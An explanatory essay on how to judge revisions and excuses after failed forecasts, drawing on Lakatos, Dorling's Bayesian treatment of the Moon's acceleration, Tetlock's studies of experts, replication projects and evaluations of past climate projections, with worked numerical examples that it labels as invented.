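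A revision is unconfirmed (ad hoc₂) if it makes new predictions but none has come true. In 1924 Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed a theory whose new predictions all failed. Zahar applied the same label to revisions that nobody has tested yet. A critic of forecasts should distinguish failed revisions from untested ones, since a revision may be untested only because it is recent.

The last complaint (ad hoc₃) can apply even to a revision whose predictions come true. Ptolemy's astronomy was meant to explain the heavens by uniform motion in circles, but to fit the observations he used the equant, a point away from the centre of the circle from which the motion would look uniform. Copernicus complained that this broke Ptolemy's own rules. Few forecasters have a method strict enough for a revision to violate, so this complaint matters less for them. But it is fair when a forecaster's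 explanation for this year's miss contradicts the one they gave last year.

Only the complaint that a revision adds nothing testable shows that its author has taken on no new risk.

### Listing what each version rules out

Philosophers have never found a good way to measure the content of a theory. For a forecast, three steps give a rough idea:

1. List the outcomes that the old claim ruled out.
2. List the outcomes that the new claim rules out, leaving out any whose result people already know.
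3. Ask how likely someone with a rival view would think each of these outcomes.

How much the claim risks depends on the total probability, under the rival view, of the outcomes on the list, not on how many there are. That total is the chance that the claim will fail if the rival view is right. "Battery prices will not double next month" rules out an enormous range of prices but has almost no chance of being wrong. The rival should be a view that somebody holds, or a simple baseline such as "recent trends will continue", because any claim looks risky when compared with an implausible one.

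The following example is invented. In 2025 an analyst predicts that by the end of 2030 battery packs will cost less than $60 per kilowatt-hour of storage on average. A sceptic thinks that prices are close to a floor and gives this a one-in-five chance. When the date arrives, the average is $75. Iron-based packs, which make up five eighths of the market, average $66, and nickel-based packs average $90. A few manufacturers sell packs for less than $60. The analyst could narrow the claim in either of these ways:

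- "By the end of 2032, efficient manufacturers will sell packs for less than $60." When someone asks which manufacturers are efficient, the analyst says the ones that sell for less than $60.
- "By the end of 2032, iron-based packs will average less than $60. My forecast failed because a shortage made nickel expensive. When nickel returns to its 2025 price, the gap between the two kinds of pack will shrink from $24 to less than $12."

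| Claim | What it rules out | Sceptic's probability for that |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | All packs average $60 or more at the end of 2030 | 80% |
| Efficient manufacturers | Nobody sells a pack for less than $60 at the end of 2032 | 2% |
| Iron-based packs | They average $60 or more at the end of 2032 | 85% |
| Nickel shortage | The gap is still $12 or more once nickel is back at its 2025 price | 80% |

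The claim about efficient manufacturers has almost no risk, because it will very probably come true even if the sceptic is right about everything. The claim about iron-based packs is as risky as the original, and the nickel explanation adds a further risk. If the sceptic is right, the prediction about iron-based packs has a 15% chance of success and the one about the gap has a 20% chance. The chance that both succeed is then 0.15 × 0.20, or 3%, if they are independent, and at most 15% however they are connected, so a sceptic who saw both come true would have good reason to think again.

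A different rival would change these numbers. An optimist who expects all prices to fall by 5% a year would put iron-based packs at $66 × 0.95², just under $60, by the end of 2032, so the prediction about iron-based packs can't show whether the analyst or the optimist has the better theory. That requires the prediction about the gap, because taking 5% a year off both prices would leave a gap of about $22.

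The claim about efficient manufacturers might have been as risky as the one about iron if "efficient" had meant something that doesn't depend on price, such as making more than 50 gigawatt-hours of packs a year.

### Two rescues that researchers tested

Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light was a wave in a medium called the ether, and that the Earth moved through it. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect this motion. They split a beam of light, sent the two halves along arms at right angles to each other, and let mirrors bring them back together. If both arms have length L and the apparatus moves through the ether at speed v, the round trips should take

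- along the direction of motion: (2L/c) / (1 − v²/c²)
- across it: (2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²).

If the Earth moved through the ether, turning the apparatus should have shifted the pattern of light and dark bands where the beams met. Michelson and Morley found no shift close to the expected size. To save the ether theory, George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz independently proposed that objects moving through the ether shrink along their direction of motion by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), which would make the two beams' travel times equal. At the Earth's orbital speed, the shrinkage is about five parts in a billion, and a ruler can't reveal it because the ruler shrinks too.

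Popper used the Lorentz contraction in 1934 as an example of an ad hoc assumption because he believed it had no testable consequences of its own. Lorentz had said much the same in 1892, on the grounds that nobody knew how molecular forces worked. In 1959 the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum replied that the contraction was testable. Giovanelli explains in *Lorentz Contraction Vs. Einstein Contraction* that Grünbaum drew on Hans Reichenbach's earlier distinction between the contraction Lorentz proposed and the one in Einstein's theory.

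Grünbaum's evidence was an experiment that Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike published in 1932, using arms of unequal length. If the contraction is real and nothing else changes, the difference between the two travel times is

2(L₁ − L₂) / (c√(1 − v²/c²)).

Under the contraction hypothesis, light takes the same time to travel along both arms of an interferometer if the arms are equal in length, whatever the speed of the apparatus. This would explain why Michelson and Morley saw no shift in the interference bands. If the arms are unequal, the difference in travel time depends on the speed, which should change as the Earth spins and orbits the Sun. The bands should therefore have drifted over the course of a day and a year, but Kennedy and Thorndike found no such drift. Evans reports in *On the Falsity of the Fitzgerald–Lorentz Contraction Hypothesis* that Grünbaum concluded the experiment had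 falsified the hypothesis. If Grünbaum was right, the hypothesis was testable.

Popper admitted his mistake but insisted that the contraction was still more ad hoc than Einstein's theory, which he said showed that ad hocness is a matter of degree. Lakatos thought that Popper was confusing two different complaints. Physicists at the time had called the contraction ad hoc because nothing confirmed it, and they were right. For instance, if motion squeezes a transparent solid in one direction, we might expect the solid to split a ray of light in two. Lord Rayleigh and DeWitt Brace looked for this effect and didn't find it.

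Philosophers still disagree about Grünbaum's example. Worrall accepts that Grünbaum showed the contraction had testable content of its own. *Independent Testability* argues that the Kennedy–Thorndike experiment is too similar to Michelson and Morley's to count as a separate test. That dispute doesn't affect the work of Rayleigh and Brace, though they tested the contraction only together with an assumption about how shrinking affects glass and other materials. Lorentz, who proposed the contraction, was among those who mistakenly called it untestable when they had merely failed to think of a test.

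Psychologists have more directly tested a defense of failed claims. In 2015 the Reproducibility Project: Psychology published its attempts to repeat 100 studies. Most failed to reproduce the original result. Some critics replied that these failures provided little evidence about the original findings, because the replications were too small and the teams had not followed expert advice on their protocols, the detailed instructions for running a study.

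Ebersole, Mathur, Baranski and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, tested this excuse on ten of the studies, chosen because their original authors had raised concerns about the replication design before anyone collected data. Only one of the ten earlier replications had found a statistically significant effect. The researchers revised the protocols and put them through formal peer review before collecting new data. Several laboratories then ran both the old and the revised protocols, with enough participants to detect fairly small effects. If faulty protocols were to blame, the revised ones should have produced clearly larger effects, but if the original findings were exaggerated, both versions should have produced small effects.

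| Studies | Median effect size (r) |
|---|---|
| Original studies | 0.37 |
| Replications published in 2015 | 0.11 |
| Old protocols, run again | 0.04 |
| Revised protocols | 0.05 |

The correlation r is 0 if two things are unrelated and 1 if they go together perfectly. At 0.37, one variable accounts for about 14% of the variation in the other, and at 0.05, about 0.25%. The revised protocols produced correlations only 0.002 or 0.014 higher than the old ones, depending on the method of analysis. When Ebersole and colleagues pooled the original studies with all three sets of replications, the median effect was 0.07, and the effects were on average 78% smaller than the original ones.

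The critics' excuse was reasonable because they named a specific fault that other researchers could correct, and implied that correcting it would make a difference. Correcting it made almost no difference in these ten studies. The original authors had objected to these designs in advance, so the excuse should have been more likely to hold for them than for other studies. Still, ten studies can't show that protocols never matter. A critic could now say that the revised protocols were faulty too, but would have to name the fault and predict what would happen without it.

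### Narrowing a claim for a good reason

Lakatos's conditions seem too strict for revisions that narrow a claim's scope. A claim about all battery packs already includes the claim about iron-based ones, so an analyst who retreats from the wider claim to the narrower one rules out less than before. The same is true of any limit on scope, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes of the theorem on polyhedra. Yet scientists limit their claims all the time, often rightly. For example, physicists say that the simple gas law, by which pressure times volume is proportional to temperature, fails for dense gases, and nobody accuses them of moving the goalposts.

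Lakatos requires a new theory to keep only the *unrefuted* part of the old one, so the analyst loses nothing by giving up the failed forecast about nickel-based packs. But the new claim must also predict something extra, and a limit alone doesn't add a prediction.

The extra prediction can come from the reason for the limit. Lakatos held that people should judge a theory together with its auxiliary assumptions, and the reason for a limit is one of these. The gas law fails at high density because molecules take up space and attract one another. The law should therefore fail by different amounts for different gases, and fail badly when a gas is close to turning liquid. Physicists can check both predictions, neither of which the old law made.

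The nickel shortage also makes the analyst's revised claim testable. It implies that the gap between the two kinds of pack will shrink when nickel gets cheaper, which the original forecast did not imply. People can also check the explanation before 2032 by looking up nickel prices. The analyst blames nickel for more than $12 of the gap. If a nickel-based pack contains 0.7 kilograms of nickel per kilowatt-hour (another invented figure), the price of nickel must have risen by more than $17 a kilogram since 2025 for the explanation to hold. If it rose by only $3, the explanation is wrong, and the analyst has limited the forecast without a valid reason.

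Sometimes a forecaster can see where a claim failed but not why. Suppose self-driving taxis catch on in dry cities but not in wet ones, and nobody can explain the difference. The forecaster can legitimately narrow the claim to dry cities, provided they record the wet cities as failures and become less confident about the rest of the claim.

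## Working out how far confidence should have fallen

After a failed prediction, "less confident" could mean anything from a shrug to giving the theory up. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives a way to work out the amount. It is easiest to use with *odds*, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9, and a probability of 0.5 means odds of 1. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by themselves plus one. The rule is

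new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false).

Suppose the battery analyst's theory of falling costs implied an 80% chance that packs would average less than $60 by the end of 2030, and the sceptic's view implied a 20% chance. Failure was then 20% likely under the theory and 80% likely under the sceptic's view, so it divides the odds on the theory by four. Someone who had been 80% sure of the theory, and otherwise believed the sceptic, should now be 50% sure. Someone who had been 50% sure should now be 20% sure.

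But the analyst also blames a nickel shortage, and if the shortage deserves some of the blame, the theory deserves less. In 1979 Jon Dorling, a philosopher at the University of Amsterdam, published a way to divide the blame. His *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982) reduced it to two short formulas. His main example is a problem about the Moon.

### The Moon's acceleration

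By the eighteenth century, astronomers had noticed that the Moon seemed to be speeding up. It ran ahead of its expected place by about 10 arcseconds after one century, and the gap grew with the square of the time. Over twenty centuries, the gap would be more than a degree, or about twice the Moon's width. In 1787 Pierre-Simon Laplace explained this with Newton's theory. The pull of the other planets is slowly making the Earth's orbit more circular, which speeds up the Moon. His figure matched the observations, and astronomers took this as a triumph for Newton.

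The match was an accident. In 1853, Adams reworked the calculation in *On the Secular Variation of the Mean Motion* and remarked that it is very easy in such problems to neglect things that turn out to matter. With the neglected terms restored, Newton's theory accounted for only about 6 of the 10 arcseconds. Arthur Cayley got the same result with a new method in *On the Secular Acceleration of the Moon's Mean Motion* (1862).

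Astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that the Earth turns at a steady rate. The tides slow the Earth's rotation, so the day is getting longer, and anyone who measures time in days will see the Moon cover a little more of its orbit in each one. This explanation was right, but astronomers adopted it before they had good evidence. They had treated a set of observations as strong support for Newton's theory, then treated the same observations as a minor embarrassment when they turned out to conflict with it. Dorling argued that this was good reasoning, even though it looks like a double standard.

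### Dividing the blame

Let T be Newton's theory, H the auxiliary assumption that nothing changes the Earth's rotation enough to matter, and E the acceleration that astronomers observed. Dorling's calculation rests on four assumptions:

1. T and H together rule out E.
2. If H is false, E is equally probable whether or not T is true, because an unsteady Earth would mislead astronomers under any theory of gravity. Call this probability q.
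3. If H is true and T is false, only some rival theories would lead anyone to expect E. Let r be their share of the belief that goes to rivals, so that the probability of E is rq.
4. Before the result, T and H were independent.

Writing h for the probability of H before the result,

- probability of E if T is true = q(1 − h)
- probability of E if T is false = rqh + q(1 − h).

Dividing the first line by the second gives the factor that Bayes' rule needs. The q cancels, which leaves

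new odds on T = old odds on T ÷ (1 + r × old odds on H).

The same steps applied to H give

new odds on H = old odds on H × r × old probability that T is false.

Dorling guessed that an astronomer of the time would have given T a probability of 0.9 and H a probability of 0.6, or odds of 9 and 1.5. He chose 1/50 for r. After the one awkward result, the odds on Newton's theory become 9 ÷ (1 + 1.5/50), or about 8.74, so its probability barely falls, from 0.9 to 0.897. The odds on the auxiliary assumption of a steady Earth become 1.5 × 1/50 × 0.1, or 0.003, so its probability falls from 0.6 to about 0.003.

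In 1979 Dorling thought that this lopsided outcome might depend on the precision of astronomy. He included a factor of 1/20 for the chance of coming within 10% of the observed value. That factor is part of q, so it cancels, and the method works equally well for rough forecasts. Precision does matter when a prediction succeeds. If Laplace's calculation had been correct, the same figures would have multiplied the odds on Newton's theory by about 30.

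### What the rivals expected

The table shows that most of the blame can fall on the more probable of the two statements, contrary to what most people would guess. The first three rows are Dorling's own cases, and the last two change only r.

| T before | H before | r | T after | H after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1/50 | 0.897 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 1/50 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1/50 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
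| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.91 |

In the second and third rows, H starts out more probable than T but still collapses because r is small. Abandoning Newton's theory would have done little to explain the Moon's acceleration. Nearly all the serious alternatives in the 1850s had equations that work the same way forwards and backwards in time, and such theories give no lasting acceleration either. Theories in which gravity takes time to travel could produce one, but Laplace had shown that an appealing class of them made it far too large unless gravity travelled enormously faster than light. Dorling thought it generous to assign 2% of the belief in rival theories to those that could explain the acceleration.

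A quick check is to multiply r by the odds on H. If the product is well below 1, the theory's odds fall only slightly. If it is 1, they halve, and if it is 99, they fall to a hundredth of their earlier value.

The last row is closer to the position of most forecasters. Suppose the forecaster who predicted self-driving taxis in most large American cities by 2030 had been 90% sure that the technology was improving fast enough (T) and 99% sure that regulators wouldn't hold it up (H). Everyone who doubted the technology expected few such taxis in 2030, so r is 1. In 2030, a fifth of taxis drive themselves, and the forecaster blames the regulators. The odds on T drop from 9 to 9 ÷ (1 + 99), or 0.09, a probability of about 0.08. Interference by regulators could explain the miss, but the forecaster had thought it very unlikely, and the doubters expected a miss even without it. Dorling thinks that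 the social sciences are usually in this position, and gives Marx's prediction about workers' living standards as an example.

A rescue is therefore cheap when the result surprised the rivals too, and expensive when they had expected it.

### Probabilities from before the failure

Now suppose the taxi forecaster says regulators were always as likely as not to interfere. With H at 0.5 instead of 0.99, T falls only to 0.82. Changing that one number after the failure has made an improbable theory look probable. An assumption used to rescue a theory must therefore keep the probability it had before the failure. The forecaster may sincerely remember worrying about regulators, since people often feel afterwards that they saw trouble coming.

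The original forecast limits what the forecaster can claim here. With T at 0.9 and H at 0.99, the prediction had a probability of 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89. Nobody can give a prediction an 89% chance while believing that regulators have a 50% chance of sinking it. When a prediction comes true only if T and H both hold, and the rivals all expected it to fail, the formula for T simplifies to

new probability of T = (t − f) ÷ (1 − f),

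where t is the old probability of the theory and f is the probability the forecaster gave to the prediction. A critic who knows those two numbers doesn't need to ask about H. If t was 0.9 and f was 0.89, little of the theory survives. If f was only 0.6, the forecaster had admitted that a good deal could go wrong besides the theory, which keeps a probability of 0.75.

In *How to never be wrong*, the psychologist Gershman (2018) similarly defines an ad hoc assumption in Bayesian terms, as one that was improbable beforehand but would make the awkward result very likely. Gershman argues that someone who uses such assumptions to keep a well-supported theory may be reasoning correctly, even if it looks like bias. That depends on the support being real. Gershman also assumes that the excuse, if true, would lead us to expect almost exactly what happened, and many excuses don't. For example, interference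 by regulators might have held the taxis to two fifths of the market instead of one fifth. If the excuse makes the observed result only half as probable as the rival view does, the odds on the theory halve again.

### Objections to the calculation

Michael Strevens, a philosopher of science, objected in 2001 that this kind of sum mixes blame with other information. An astronomer in the 1850s learned that T and H could not both be true, but also learned what the Moon was doing. Dorling's figures allow us to separate the effects:

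| What the astronomer knows | Odds on Newton | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 9 | 0.90 |
| T and H are not both true | 3.6 | 0.78 |
| The Moon is speeding up by the observed amount | 8.74 | 0.897 |

Newton's theory loses a fair amount from the conflict and then regains nearly all of it, because its rivals were badly placed to explain the acceleration. Strevens wanted to count only the loss as blame. Gershman adopts his formula, which is

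new P(T) = P(T) × (1 − P(H given T)) ÷ (1 − P(H given T) × P(T)).

If T and H are independent, this is Dorling's formula with r set to 1.

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that Strevens had oversimplified the problem. His formula gives the right new probability only if the evidence affects T solely by ruling out the combination of T and H, and they argued that this assumption is much stronger than it seems. It fails for the Moon because, on Dorling's figures, the observed acceleration was 2.4 times as probable if Newton was right and the Earth unsteady as if Newton was wrong.

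The assumption can fail much more badly than that. Einstein and the Dutch physicist Wander de Haas devised an experiment to test whether magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. The effect was real, but its size differed from the prediction by a factor of two. Physicists could find no error in the calculation and no disturbance that might explain the discrepancy, so H started with odds that Dorling puts at 1,000 or more. By Strevens's formula, the odds on the theory should have fallen to about a thousandth of their earlier value. Physicists instead took the result as strong support, and Dorling thinks they were right, because without such currents there was hardly any reason to expect an effect anywhere near that size. Relativistic quantum mechanics later explained the factor of two.

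Dorling's total is the right number for deciding how much to believe a theory now, because it includes everything the result revealed. Strevens's number is still worth calculating because it shows how much of the theory's survival depends on its rivals having done badly. A forecaster who relies on their failure needs to be able to name rivals that gave the result a low probability.

Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, makes a more basic objection. She calls the Moon calculation "Dorling's homework problem" because anyone who knows which answer they want can look for probabilities that produce it. Swapping T and H throughout gives Newton's theory a probability of 0.003 and the steady Earth 0.897. She also distrusts Dorling's original figure of 0.003 for the steady Earth. Astronomers had only modest evidence that the Earth turns steadily, which was a good reason not to blame Newton yet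 but wasn't evidence that the Earth is slowing down. To get that evidence, they had to investigate the tides separately.

Elliott Sober, another philosopher, argues in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem* (2004) that a calculation based on one person's degrees of belief gives nobody else a reason to accept its conclusion. He instead uses only the probability of the evidence under each combination of hypothesis and assumption. In his example, a man tests positive for tuberculosis, but the doctor doesn't know which of two test kits produced the result. One kit gives a positive result for 99.7% of people with the disease and 0.2% of people without it. For the other kit, the figures are 99% and 0.5%. With the first kit, a positive result is about 500 times as probable if the man has the disease as if he doesn't. With the second, it is 198 times as probable. The result is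 therefore strong evidence of tuberculosis whichever kit the doctor used, but very weak evidence about which kit it was. This shows that the same evidence can bear much more strongly on a hypothesis than on an auxiliary assumption, whatever anyone believed beforehand. But Sober could calculate these probabilities only because the makers had tried each kit on 2,000 people whose condition they already knew, and forecasters of a new technology have no comparable data.

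Mayo is right that the formula doesn't determine its own inputs, but the inputs don't all matter equally. In the third row of Dorling's cases, swapping only the two starting probabilities doesn't reverse the verdict on Newton. To reverse it, a critic must also change the claim about who expected the result, which others can often check against what the rivals published beforehand.

Theories that nobody has thought of yet are harder to deal with. Dorling's figures leave a probability of 0.1 for all the alternatives to Newton's theory combined, including the unknown ones. Mayo quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who despaired of estimating how probable a result is if a theory is false in some unspecified way, because "we would have to predict the future course of the history of science." Hartmann (2024), in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, defends Bayesian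 methods in general but agrees that this is a real gap, since a theory that nobody has imagined has no starting probability of its own. Salmon's solution was to compare only two known theories. On Dorling's figures, Newton's theory began 450 times as probable as the few rivals that could explain the Moon, and ended 180 times as probable. This comparison requires no guess about unknown theories, but it can't give an overall probability for Newton's theory.

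Given these objections, three decimal places make 0.897 look more precise than it is. The formula is more useful for trying every level of confidence that an informed person might have had beforehand and seeing whether the verdict changes. Dorling thought that astronomers' confidence in H ranged from a little under 0.5 to about 0.99. Over that whole range, confidence in Newton's theory stays between 0.75 and 0.9, so the verdict doesn't change. In the taxi example, raising confidence in H from 0.5 to 0.99 lowers confidence in the theory from 0.82 to 0.08, so the verdict depends on what the forecaster believed before 2030.

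### What a missed date costs

Forecasters who expect something by 2030 usually think it could also happen in 2029 or 2034. If they wrote down a probability for each date, some of the delay in their predicted date after a miss follows from those probabilities.

Let D be the date when the event happens and F(t) the probability the forecaster originally gave to its happening by date t. Suppose date s has passed without it. The event can then happen by t only if it happens between s and t, so

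P(D ≤ t | D > s) = P(s < D ≤ t) ÷ P(D > s) = (F(t) − F(s)) ÷ (1 − F(s)).

For example, a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2030 and a 75% chance by the end of 2035. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2030, the chance that it will happen by the end of 2035 is (0.75 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 50%. The date with even odds is now five years later, even though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind. In general, when the even-odds date passes without the event, the new one is the date that originally had a 75% chance.

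A second forecaster might also have given even odds by 2030 but a 75% chance by 2032. This person was surer about the timing, so if 2030 passes without the predicted event, their even-odds date should move only two years, to 2032. If they now say 2035, they have changed their view and should explain why.

As the even-odds date moves later, the probability that the prediction comes true by any fixed date has to fall. When 2030 passed, the first forecaster's 75% for 2035 became 50%, and the 10% chance of never became 20%. If 2035 passes too, the chance of never becomes 40%. Someone who still gives 2035 a 75% chance once 2030 has passed has become more optimistic after a disappointment. There may be a good reason for that, such as a working prototype, but nothing in the original forecast justifies it.

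### "Always five years away"

The formula assumes the original forecast was right, but a long wait is also evidence that the forecast was too optimistic. For example, a forecaster might start out 80% confident in a fast view of a hypothetical technology and 20% confident in a slow one. On the fast view, the technology has about a 13% chance of arriving in any given year, so the chance that it still hasn't arrived halves every five years. On the slow view, the yearly chance is about 1.7%, and the chance that it still hasn't arrived halves every forty years.

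If the fast view is right, the even-odds date is always five years away, however long people have already waited. A forecaster who keeps repeating "five years" may therefore be perfectly consistent. What has to change is their confidence in the fast view. After n years without the technology,

odds on the fast view = 4 × 2^(−n/5) ÷ 2^(−n/40).

| Years without it | Chance of this on the fast view | Chance of this on the slow view | Confidence in the fast view | Further years to even odds |
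|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.80 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 92% | 0.69 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 25% | 84% | 0.54 | 10.8 |
| 15 | 12.5% | 77% | 0.39 | 16.2 |

The last column combines the two views, weighted by how much the forecaster should believe each at the time. The forecaster should therefore predict about seven years at the start, then eight, eleven and sixteen. Repeating "five years" every time is right only for someone who was certain of the fast view from the beginning and would stay certain however long they waited.

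Confidence should also fall more slowly than critics tend to assume. The first five years without the predicted event lower the probability of the fast view only from 0.80 to 0.69, which is too small a drop to expect the forecaster to abandon it. After fifteen such years, the slow view is more probable.

These figures assume that the forecaster has learned only that the technology hasn't arrived, but in practice there will be other news. If engineers make progress over the first ten years that was twice as probable on the fast view as on the slow one, the odds double and confidence is about 0.70 instead of 0.54. If they hit an obstacle that was twice as probable on the slow view, confidence is about 0.37.

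A late arrival can even raise confidence in the fast view above its starting level. Dorling points out that a prediction that gets an unlikely event right and only its date wrong may still support the theory behind it. Suppose the technology arrives in the eleventh year. Given that it hadn't arrived earlier, this was about 7.5 times as probable on the fast view as on the slow one, so confidence in the fast view rises from 0.54 to 0.90. The forecaster's initial prediction that it would arrive within five years would still be wrong.

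## Checking the excuses given for a failed forecast

A critic can use Bayes' rule to work out how confident to remain in a theory after a failed forecast if the excuse for the failure is true. Checking whether the excuse is true takes other evidence, and the evidence needed depends on the excuse.

For *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), the political psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts about the Soviet Union from 38 specialists, about South Africa from 26 and about Canada from 29. After the forecast period ended, he interviewed them again and asked how far they agreed with four excuses: that the conditions behind the forecast had changed, that the predicted event had nearly happened, that only the timing was off, and that forecasting politics is futile anyway. Higher numbers in the table mean stronger agreement or more confidence.

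| | Forecasters who were wrong | Forecasters who were right |
|---|---|---|
| "Conditions changed" | 6.9 | 3.7 |
| "Only the timing was off" | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| "Forecasting is futile" | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Confidence in their own reading of the situation | 6.5 | 6.8 |

The specialists who had been wrong found the excuses much more convincing than those who had been right did, and they were almost as confident in their understanding of the country. They were also more likely to say that the predicted event had nearly happened. The exception was Canada, where both groups saw a close call. Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by about one percentage point in an October 1995 referendum.

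Tetlock warned that the excuses may be sound, and the ratings can't disprove them. The specialists who had been right had their own motive for rejecting the excuses, since accepting them would make their own success look like luck. Part of the gap in the first row may also reflect genuine excuses. Forecasts tend to fail when the conditions they depended on change, so people with a genuine excuse will mostly be among those who were wrong. The gap over futility is harder to explain that way, because politics was equally unpredictable for everybody.

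Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* describes a project in which he collected experts' forecasts for almost 20 years and compared how far they changed their minds with how far Bayes' rule required. He called experts who draw on many ideas "foxes" and those who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs". According to Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, foxes surprised by a result moved about 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs 19%. Some hedgehogs moved the wrong way. If someone's confidence in a theory should have dropped from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would have stopped at about 62% and a typical hedgehog at about 74%.

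### "Conditions changed"

Outside a laboratory, some condition always changes. Tetlock and his co-authors point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that this makes a prediction beginning "all else equal" very hard to refute. A forecaster who blames changed conditions should therefore do more than name one. A reader can check the excuse by rerunning the forecaster's original reasoning with the conditions that actually occurred and seeing whether it gives the right answer.

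A projection of global warming combines a model of how the climate responds to greenhouse gases with an assumption about how much people will emit. Modellers say they are responsible for the physics but can't be expected to foresee the emissions. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) tested this defence on 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*.

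They didn't run the old models again. Instead they compared how much warming each model produced for a given amount of *forcing*, which is the change that greenhouse gases and other influences make to the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it. Warming is roughly proportional to forcing if the forcing grows slowly enough. For each projection, and for the real climate over the same years, they calculated

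3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in human-caused forcing).

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts per square metre of forcing, so multiplying the warming per unit of forcing by 3.7 gives the warming, in degrees, that would go with a doubling. A model with the right physics should give about the same figure as the real climate, even if its author badly misjudged emissions. Hausfather and colleagues called a projection consistent with the observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero.

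Ten of the 17 projections were consistent on temperature alone, and 14 were consistent after the correction. The table shows some of the projections that failed at least one test. The numbers are skill scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change.

| Projection | Temperature over time | Warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen 1988, Scenario A | Too warm (0.38) | Consistent (0.81) |
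| Hansen 1988, Scenario B | Too warm (0.48) | Consistent (0.79) |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario C | Too cool (0.66) | Too high (0.28) |
| Mitchell 1970 | Consistent (0.91) | Too high (0.41) |
| Rasool and Schneider 1971 | Too cool (0.19) | Too low (0.42) |
| Average of all 17 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

James Hansen's projections are the most famous of these, because they featured in testimony to the US Congress in 1988. He and his co-authors called Scenario B "perhaps the most plausible of the three", so that is the one to judge them by. It overestimated the warming by about 54%. But forcing in Scenario B also grew 27% faster than in reality, particularly because the scenario had too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model still warmed about a fifth too much for the forcing it received, which is within the uncertainty of the observations.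 The wrong inputs explain a little over half of the error. This is a good defence of the model, but the forecast was still wrong for anyone who used Scenario B to plan for the temperatures of 2017.

The correction also showed that Mitchell's 1970 projection got the temperature almost exactly right by luck, because two errors cancelled, much as Le Verrier's errors about Neptune's distance and mass had. The projection included only carbon dioxide's influence, which made the forcing too low. It also assumed no delay in warming while the oceans take up heat, which made the response too strong. With the correction, five failed projections matched observations and Mitchell's no longer did. A forecaster who wants to correct the inputs of a failed prediction has to accept the same correction for the successful ones.

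The rise from 10 to 14 probably overstates the models' accuracy somewhat. Uncertainty about the real forcing makes it easier for a projection to count as consistent, and the average skill score didn't improve. The method can also fail a projection unfairly. Scenario C came from the same model as the other two, so in principle it should have passed with them. But its forcing hardly changes after 2000, and under those conditions warming is no longer proportional to forcing.

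Most forecasters have no equation whose inputs they can replace, but they can look for places where the supposed obstacle was absent. Suppose a forecaster wrongly predicted that most taxis would drive themselves and blames regulators, but a few cities licensed self-driving taxis early and without limits. If most taxis in those cities drive themselves, the excuse is a good one. If only a fifth do, as in other cities, something else is holding the technology back.

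A forecaster who separates the theory from its inputs only after the forecast fails can blame every mistake on the inputs. The old climate papers stated their assumptions about carbon dioxide alongside their projections, so readers could later tell which part was physics and which part was guesswork.

### "It nearly happened"

Some near misses are real. The Quebec referendum is about as clear a case as politics offers, because the votes were counted. Other claims of a near miss depend on guesses about what might have happened. Someone who expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power could argue that the attempted coup of August 1991 would have succeeded if the plotters had been better organised. That may be true, but there is no vote count to check it against.

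Even a real near miss is a weaker excuse than it looks. If a referendum could have gone either way, a forecaster who was 95% sure of the result was overconfident, whichever side they picked. The narrow vote in Quebec therefore counts against both the people who were certain that Canada would break up and those who were certain that it wouldn't, even though the second group turned out to be right. It supports those who said the outcome was uncertain.

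People seldom apply the excuse so evenly. Collins notes that Tetlock's experts often excused their own failed forecasts as near misses, but almost none suggested excusing other people's that way. Tetlock found a related asymmetry in another part of the 1998 article, where he asked specialists about turning points in history. They tended to reject the idea that events had nearly gone another way when it threatened their favourite theory of the past, but welcomed it when their own forecast had failed. He summed up the pattern in the article's subtitle, "I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right". Both tendencies were stronger among specialists who liked simple explanations and firm answers.

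The question to ask a forecaster who excuses a failure as a near miss is whether they also discount their narrow successes. Suppose someone made 20 forecasts, and 12 came true and 8 failed. Three of the failures were near misses, and four of the successes were just as narrow.

| How the forecaster counts close calls | Score |
|---|---|
| As they turned out | 12 out of 20, or 60% |
| Near misses as successes, narrow successes unchanged | 15 out of 20, or 75% |
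| Every close call as half a success | 11.5 out of 20, or 57.5% |

Giving this forecaster credit for near misses makes the record look much better. Also discounting the forecasts that barely came true leaves the score about where it was, as it probably would for most people with a long record.

Tetlock tried a version of this check on his own data. Hedgehogs, who had done worse than foxes, objected that some of their misses were close and others were "the right mistake", meaning it had been better to be safe than sorry. He adjusted the scoring in several ways to allow for these objections, but according to Collins, none of the adjustments closed the gap.

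### "Only the timing was off"

No observation could ever contradict "It will happen eventually". The forecaster should therefore give a date by which the forecast will have failed if the event hasn't happened, and say how likely the event is by then. The date should be early enough that some of the people involved will still be alive to check.

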